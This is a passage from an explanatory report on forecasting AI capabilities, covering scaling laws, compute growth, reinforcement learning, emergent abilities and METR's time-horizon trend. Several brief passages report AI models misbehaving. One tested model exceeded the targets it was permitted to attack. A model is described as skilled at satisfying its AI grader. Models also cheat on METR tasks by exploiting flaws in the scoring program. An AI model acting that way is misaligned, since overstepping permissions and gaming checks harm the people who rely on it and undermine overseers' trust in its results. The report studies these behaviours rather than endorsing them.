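Here $y$ is the error, $x$ is the computation, $a$ is the floor and $b$ sets the height of the curve. Well below the break, which is at $d$, the part of the error above the floor falls with exponent $c_0$. Well above it the exponent is $c_0 + c_1$, and $f$ sets how gradual the change is. With $c_1 = -0.04$ and $f = 0.5$, the slowdown is mild. At $x = d/100$, the bracket changes the result by two parts in a million, so no experiment at that scale could detect the coming slowdown. At $x = 100d$, the part of the error above the floor is 20% larger than the earlier runs would have suggested. The formula fits breaks well when the data come near them, but it can't find one far beyond the data.

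Still, the best public test of step 2 went well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how, shortly after training began, the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code. It did this by fitting a power law with a floor to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Because OpenAI trained the small models by the same method as the large one, the result supports extrapolating across four orders of magnitude of computation when the method stays the same. It is much weaker evidence about a successor trained by a new method.

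### Effective compute and what could slow it

Step 1 says that the computation will keep coming. *From AGI to ASI* estimates the growth of effective compute from three factors. Computation per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade, and algorithms have needed about a third as much computation each year to reach the same performance. Together these give

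$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25,$$

which the paper rounds down to tenfold a year. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computation behind the largest training runs.

The third factor, algorithmic efficiency, is the least certain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved every eight months, with a margin of error from five to fourteen months, which means efficiency grew between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* also cites a newer estimate of about sixfold a year. Combined with growth in the other two factors, a threefold yearly gain would multiply effective compute by about 1,400 over three years, and a sixfold gain would multiply it by about 11,000.

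Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of such efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed the period's main innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a factor of 10. Adding other innovations from published work brought the total to less than 100. They found most of the missing gain by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network at several model sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation.

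For example, suppose an old and a new method do equally well at one unit of computation, and that beyond this their losses above the floor fall as $C^{-0.05}$ and $C^{-0.06}$, respectively. The old method then needs $C^{1.2}$ units to match the new one at $C$. That is ten times as much computation when the new method uses 100,000 units, and a hundred times as much when it uses 10 billion. The efficiency gain therefore depends heavily on the scale at which it is measured.

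It also means that the three factors don't vary independently. If spending on hardware levelled off while the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about 4.6 years instead of three. But algorithmic gains that depend on larger runs would shrink too, so the 4.5-fold estimate would be too high.

Spending cannot grow at that rate for much longer. An industry that spends $100 billion a year on hardware and raises this 2.5-fold annually would be spending nearly $10 trillion a year after five years, about a third of annual US output. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be technically feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. They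 thought such a run might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so whether anyone would pay for it depended on how useful earlier models proved.

Data is a nearer limit for the Chinchilla recipe, because a hundredfold increase in computation needs ten times as much text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Aschenbrenner counted roughly 30 trillion in a large public copy of the web. A developer following the recipe would use up those 30 trillion at about 460 times Chinchilla's computation, or $2.7\times10^{26}$ operations, which is roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025. After that, a bigger model would lower the loss only a little. Under Hoffmann's original constants, a model of unlimited size that read those 30 trillion tokens once would still have a loss of 1.76.

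Developers can reuse text when they run short of it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, which would allow about 16 times as much computation. Private data, images and model-generated text may add more, and *From AGI to ASI* suggests that models could overcome the shortage relatively smoothly by training on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This may well work, but the resulting runs would differ in kind from those that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. *From AGI to ASI* itself treats continued rapid growth to the end of the decade and a plateau by then as open possibilities.

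### When a small model matches an older large one

Many people now argue for scaling by pointing to efficiency gains. When a new small model does as well as an older large one, they reason that the same improvements should also work on a large model and make it far better than anything before it. If the new methods have the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation, a developer who uses as much computation as last time gets the effect of a run ten times larger.

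This works only if the gain persists at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues find that some gains, such as the transformer's, grow with scale. But their results also imply that architectural progress did little for small models up to 2023, so a sudden large improvement in a small model is a reason to look for another cause, such as better training data.

An obvious candidate is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. These outputs include worked answers that the small model might never have found for itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compares distillation with direct reinforcement learning in models with 32 billion parameters. The model trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47% on a hard mathematics competition, while the model distilled from DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model scored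 72.6%. The extra 25 points came from the larger model. Developers couldn't improve the best existing model this way, because it has no better model to learn from.

For an efficiency gain to produce a more capable model, it must also extend beyond the tests that showed it, and the developer must use it to improve the model rather than to sell the same ability for less. Prices are a poor guide to efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by between 5-fold and 13-fold a year since 2023, depending on the estimate, which is faster than improvements in hardware and algorithms can easily explain. It attributes the difference partly to competition and cheaper ways of running models.

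OpenAI sells a large, expensive line of models called Astra and a cheaper line called Sol, and it released new versions of both on the same day in November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the new GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in knowledge work, coding and science. This matches the score of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but GPT-6.2 Sol costs about 15% as much per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62.

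So the larger model was better, as the inference predicts, but it is doubtful that it was "far better". To judge that, we can compare the gap between the two lines in each generation. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points on the version of the index then in use. GPT-6 Sol had 48 on that version, according to the figures in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The gap was five points then and five points again in November. Both lines improved by a similar amount, which suggests that the gains carried over to the larger scale but didn't grow there. This is only weak evidence, because the two versions of the index use different tests and a point may not be worth the same on both.

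The cost figure also needs care. A fall to 15% in 75 days would amount to a ten-thousandfold gain if it continued for a year, far more than any estimate of algorithmic progress. Most of the difference already existed in September, when GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26. GPT-6.1 Sol, at $0.72 per task, came within a point of Astra. The comparison also uses both models at their most expensive settings, and it measures running costs, while the argument is about training costs.

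OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, and its publications don't rule out that Sol learned from Astra's outputs. OpenAI clearly used part of the gain to lower prices. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces a 20% cut in Astra's token prices and reports that the new Astra scores 5.2 points more than the old one on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also put some effort into behaviour. It tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

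How much the larger model adds also depends on the test. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. On a trial robotics test by Artificial Analysis, the two models score 78 and 79. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz says reactions to the new Astra were mostly negative. He finds it very good at hard problems and at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wants. If he is right, some of the five points come from skill at satisfying the grader.

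### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Much of the recent scaling has been in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The developer has the model try each problem many times, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way can make better use of extra computation when they answer.

The returns follow a different curve from loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on experiments and found that success rates rise along an S-shaped curve:

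$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}.$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before this training, $R_{\max}$ is the limit it approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $R_{\max}$, and $k$ sets the steepness. For example, a model that starts at 30%, has a limit of 60% and gets halfway with 10 units (with $k=1$) reaches 45% at 10 units, 57.3% at 100 and 59.7% at 1,000. The last tenfold increase adds only 2.4 percentage points. Khatri and colleagues could predict a run of 100,000 chip-hours from its early part, so reinforcement learning has become more predictable, but they were predicting the approach to a limit. Some changes of method only got the model to its limit faster, while others raised the limit.

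In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more computation to answer questions raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. Ord estimated that the same rise would take about 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning. This pessimistic estimate is weak evidence for a general rate because it comes from one model and one test, and methods have improved since.

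Early growth in reinforcement learning also added little to total training computation. When reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of the total, multiplying it by ten adds only 9%. Once it accounts for half, another tenfold increase makes the whole run use 5.5 times as much computation. On these grounds, Josh You of Epoch AI predicted in *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025) that the very fast growth in reasoning training would soon slow to the growth rate of training computation overall, perhaps within a year.

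Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems. This suggests that the training made existing abilities more reliable but added few new ones. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that longer and more varied training did produce solutions the original model never found in any number of attempts. If Yue and colleagues are right about most cases, reinforcement learning depends on abilities the model gained in the first stage of training, and neither stage can substitute for the other for long.

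Using more computation when a model answers a question also has limits. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt and a program can reliably check its solutions, its chance of success within 50 attempts is $1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$. If its chance per attempt is zero, more attempts won't help, and without a reliable checker it may give a wrong answer even when one of its 50 attempts is correct. Long reasoning does better than independent attempts because the model can build on earlier work, but returns still diminish. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for one model at five effort settings.

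| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens (millions) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

Raising effort from low to medium adds nine points and uses less than twice as many tokens, while raising it from high to maximum adds two points and uses more than twice as many. A developer pays for training once, but someone must pay for every long answer, so few customers may be willing to buy the service that achieves the maximum-effort score.

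### What to credit to scale

GPT-4.5 was the closest thing to a public test of scaling up the first stage of training. OpenAI presented it as its largest model yet, without the reasoning training that o1 had received. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 9.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%. The much cheaper o3-mini, which did have reasoning training, scored 87.3%. Greater scale helped a lot, but using computation for reasoning helped far more on this kind of problem.

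OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, because further training of a smaller model brought quicker improvements than another giant run. It expected training computation to rise again with GPT-6, once reinforcement learning required more of it. If the estimate is right, a graph of ability against release date does not show how ability changes with computation.

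Even with complete records, it would be difficult to divide the credit between scale and ideas. Suppose a model scores 40, a tenfold larger first stage alone would raise the score to 46, reinforcement learning alone would raise it to 44, and both together raise it to 58. The larger first stage accounts for 6 of the 18 points gained if it is counted first and 14 if it is counted last, and both calculations are correct. The two changes raise the score more together than the sum of their separate gains, just as the transformer helped more with more computation. No experiment can determine how much of that joint effect belongs to scale and how much to ideas.

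Forecasters can avoid the problem by saying what they expect a developer to increase. Under the broad definition of scaling, which includes computation used while answering, the 14-point gain from GPT-6 Astra's lowest setting to its highest comes entirely from scale. Hoffmann's formula predicts none of it, because the model's parameters and its loss on ordinary text are the same at every setting.

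## From lower error to abilities: how well a successor's skills can be forecast

Step 3 of the argument is that lower loss brings predictable gains on tasks. Forecasters have tried to establish this in two ways. Some relate a model's score on each task to its loss and extend the relation to larger models. Others plot what models can do against their release dates, without using loss, which takes less information but explains less.

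### Sudden abilities and the choice of scoring rule

The main difficulty in forecasting a successor's skills is what *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, and which therefore could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply only at about 13 billion parameters.

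Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. For example, a ten-token answer might count only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

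| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Per-token accuracy can improve steadily while the share of answers with every token correct stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. With a per-token accuracy of 0.6 and long enough answers, a model would probably fail every question on a 100-question test, and a researcher would conclude that it lacked the ability.

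Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the models improved gradually with size. When they asked many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

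So a sudden jump in a score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. But the jump still matters to the people who use the model. A nurse can't use a ten-character patient code with one character wrong, so a rise in per-token accuracy from 0.8 to 0.99 makes a useless model useful to her.

The explanation also doesn't make the jump easy to predict. A forecaster might measure per-token accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in three successive models. If accuracy rises by another 0.1, the next model will get 35% of the answers right. If the error rate instead falls by a third, as it did last time, accuracy will be about 0.87 and the score only 24%. The forecaster can't tell from these measurements which will happen, and raising accuracy to the tenth power turns a small difference in accuracy into a much larger one in the score.

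On multiple-choice tests, a model's choice depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, a complication that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied in a follow-up paper in 2024. A small model might give the right option a probability of 0.30 and none of the others more than 0.28, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give the right option 0.40 but a popular misconception 0.45, so it answers incorrectly even though it is better at predicting the right answer.

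### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which describes the company's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss, also contains a forecast of an ability. Before training ended, OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computation. The researchers avoided the problem of sudden jumps by working with the logarithm of the pass rate. For a group of problems they fitted

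$$-\text{average of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

where $C$ is the training computation and $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants. A rise in the pass rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 counts for as much in this formula as a rise from 1 in 10 to certainty, so progress becomes visible long before the model is any use.

The forecast was very accurate for one group of problems and nearly as accurate for most of the others, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. This is good evidence for step 3, since GPT-4 was new and far larger than the models used to make the forecast. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Researchers have nothing to extrapolate from when small models fail every attempt at a problem, and those are the problems people most want forecasts for.

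OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. In one test, models judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, when a wise bet happened to lose or a foolish one happened to win. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones because they were more inclined to judge the bet by its result. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, whereas anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected it to do worse than its predecessors.

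### Loss and scores on 46 tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often a simple rule connects loss to task scores. They re-examined results from an earlier study, in which Gadre and colleagues had trained language models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 established tasks. Gadre and colleagues had proposed the rule

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

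where $x$ is the loss on text held back from training, $y$ is the task score, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted for each task. If the rule holds, a graph of $y$ against $e^{cx}$ is a straight line, and a forecaster can extend it.

The line fitted closely for 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, as the loss fell, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to follow a line, or showed no trend. The paper's main text sorts the tasks by the shape of their curves and gives no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another researcher might put the share somewhat higher or lower.

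Small models are only guessing on some of these tasks, and scores at the guessing level show no trend, whatever happens at larger scales. The 39% figure therefore can't be taken as the share of a frontier model's abilities that are predictable. Lourie and colleagues give an example from another set of experiments, where scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed unrelated to loss. Those models had losses too similar for a trend to show, and it appeared once the comparison covered a wider range.

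Their results on measuring loss are more worrying for step 3. The researchers compared two groups of models trained on different collections of web text. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to scores on a test of common-sense sentence completion. When they measured it on computer code, one group appeared to do much better than the other at the same loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group appeared to do better. There is no single loss from which to predict abilities, and a developer who changes the training text for a successor may also change how its loss relates to its scores.

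Small details of a test can also affect how predictable its scores are. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean line in another. The studies used different models, formatting and numbers of answer choices.

The average score over many tasks is much easier to forecast than the score on a single task. If ten abilities each appear suddenly, but each at a different model size, the average rises by ten points each time. A forecaster could then predict with some confidence that the next model will score 70 instead of 60, without knowing which ability it will gain. That may be enough for an investor, but it won't help a hospital that needs to know whether the next model can read X-rays.

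### Learning the curves from past training runs

If no simple formula fits every task, a program can learn the different curves from examples. Hu, Pan and colleagues (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026) trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's scores will develop. Their examples came from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, and the probabilities the partly trained model gives to each of about 256,000 words of text, and forecasts the scores for the remaining 80%.

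The new method's mean error was 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped "logistic" law, which the researchers fitted separately to each task, had a mean error of 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true later values of the loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The new method's uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated, with its 80% ranges containing the actual score 77.6% of the time.

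These errors make the forecasts look better than they are, because small models' scores don't vary much on some tests. On Massive Multitask Language Understanding, predicting the average score of the earlier models gives an error of 3.9 points. The logistic law reduces this only to 3.6, while the new method reduces it to 2.0. On the sentence-completion test, where scores varied more, the corresponding errors are 6.6, 4.0 and 0.5.

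Hu and colleagues attributed about 90% of the improvement to learning how scores had developed in past runs, and the other 10% to the word-by-word probabilities. The average loss didn't improve predictions once the predictor had the earlier scores. So a model's skills became more predictable in these experiments mostly because its earlier scores predicted its later ones, which gives step 3 less support than the headline figures suggest.

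There is some reason to think the method could work on larger models. It also did well on models with up to 12 billion parameters, 12 times as large as any in its examples, and on one with a partly different architecture. The logistic law's errors there were about four times as large as on familiar kinds of run.

Forecasting a frontier successor is harder, however. The predictor needs the first fifth of the training run whose outcome it forecasts, so it extrapolates across a fivefold increase in computation, while Aschenbrenner tried to extrapolate across a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute. It can't forecast the abilities of a model that nobody has started to train. All 66 tasks are multiple-choice, and the runs don't include the later training and harnesses that now account for much of a model's usefulness. A large developer could train a similar predictor on its own records, which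 would cover all of this, but outsiders don't have such records.

Outsiders usually don't know a frontier model's loss either, though this has begun to change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its models over time, measured before their later training. (Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss, so a loss of 1.89 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.6.) If other companies did the same, researchers could at least test the link between loss and ability on the models people argue about.

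### How METR measures a time horizon

Without that information, most public forecasts extend a trend over calendar time. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, not the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate a time horizon.

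1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It gives the model tools and has it attempt each task six times.
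4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success declines on longer tasks. METR's first estimates for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread by the pseudonymous tdo, were 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. These two values imply that $b \approx 0.81$. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its horizon for 99% success would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks, so the last figure only illustrates how much the horizon depends on the success rate someone needs.

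A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks belong to which group could get good value from such a model.

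### From twelve hours to a working month

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon has to double $\log_2(167/12) \approx 3.8$ times to reach a working month of about 167 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the trend since 2024, 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

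The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The table shows when a model would reach 167 hours under each assumption.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
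| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

The dates in the middle column, which people usually quote, span 13 months. Uncertainty about a single model's horizon adds at least another 13 months. Every date in the last column has already passed, but METR's tasks were too short to show whether any model had reached a one-month horizon by then.

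The doubling times also predate March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but it has little effect on the doubling times. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so if it affected only the newest model in a series of eight doublings, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 93.

### Weak points in the trend

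METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, but most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20. It then added longer tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October 2026, METR's data file gave nearly the same estimate with a narrower interval, from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. But newer models soon exceeded what the longer tasks could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

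Changing the tasks can also change the trend. The January update lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made progress look faster even though the models had not changed.

The times recorded for humans are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts and the small number of attempts at each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them all by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. This would shift the dates in the table by three and a half to eight months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to better testers. If it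 did, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than the other testers would have needed, and the true growth would be faster than METR's chart suggests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues more harshly that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis makes that conclusion hard to accept for the growth rate, but partly supports it for the horizons.

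Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for models. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty for models hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' time horizons crossed much of this easier range between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes, March 2023) and OpenAI's o1 (about 40 minutes, December 2024), so the trend since 2023 may be too steep to extend. But from o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon still rose 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every 102 days.

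Models also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs, then rescores them. A run they miss counts as a success, and when a suite has few long tasks, one or two missed runs can noticeably raise a leading model's horizon.

Even an accurate trend can bend for reasons that don't appear in the data. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) attributes the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning. It predicts a return to something like the earlier pace of threefold a year in 2026 or 2027, because that training can't keep expanding so quickly, as Josh You also argued. Tenfold yearly growth means a doubling every 110 days, and threefold growth means one every 230 days. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because a curve fitted only to the early part of an S could level off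 almost anywhere. Both are good reasons not to forecast the height of a plateau, but they don't make a plateau less likely.

The tasks limit what these dates would mean. METR compares a model with a capable new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, not with an experienced employee. It found that horizons grew at similar rates in other fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. A model that reached 167 hours on this scale would have an even chance of completing a clearly specified software job that takes a person a month and ends with an automatic test.

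METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

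There are also indirect estimates for recent models. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. It also reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd's figure is itself an extrapolation from test scores, but if he means a 50% success rate, the slowest of the three trends fits it best. Starting from 12 hours in February, that trend gives 33 hours for late November, while the faster ones give 55 and 113.

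### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI models would reach on several tests a year later. They expected about 13% on MATH, the set of competition problems, but the best model scored 50%. On Massive Multitask Language Understanding they expected 57%, and the best model scored 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate interference, a problem fewer developers were working on.

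In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a large forecasting tournament how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists put the chance at 8.6%, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting in other subjects, put it at 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

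How researchers build benchmarks may explain part of this pattern. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), notes that designers often select questions because the best current models get them wrong. Models therefore score very low on such a test at first, even on questions they could answer after a small improvement. These early scores make success look further away than it is, so a forecaster who relies on them will be too pessimistic.

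Time horizons avoid that problem, but people have underestimated them too. The original paper found that they doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of roughly one hour in February 2025. At the paper's rate, the horizon would have reached 3.3 hours a year later, which is below the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. On 14 January, a METR staff member published forecasts for the whole of 2026. A month later, they wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative".

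*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. It assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the end of August 2025, but the best score was about 75%. The AI Futures Project later reviewed the scenario's forecasts for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

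The scenario's critics were sometimes too confident as well. In the thread on tdo's page, one critic noted in August 2025 that the steepest curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just managed 25 minutes, and the critic could not see how any model would close the gap in time. No model did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, by Naam's figures, so the curve was wrong by a few months. A delay of a few months matters more as such a curve steepens. In Naam's version of the scenario's chart, models can complete tasks by late 2026 that take people months, which no public measurement supports.

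People have also misjudged the speed of progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's investigation at Anthropic estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that after the investigation was published, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". By an intelligence explosion he means that AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. However, METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic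 in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate as they can a benchmark score.

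## Do rising test scores show one general ability?

Step 4 claims that gains on many tests reflect one general ability. People usually defend it by pointing out that scores on very different tests go up together. Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904 and still disagree about what it means.

### How researchers extract a general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman compared the marks of boys at a preparatory school and found that those who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that marks in two subjects have no linear relationship. Spearman's correlations were 0.83 for classics and French, 0.63 for classics and music, and 0.57 for French and music. He proposed that a single quantity, $g$ for general intelligence, explained them all.

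Factor analysis is a way of checking how well one quantity can account for a whole table of correlations. The researcher gives each test $i$ a loading $\lambda_i$, which is the correlation between scores on that test and the supposed general factor. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j.$$

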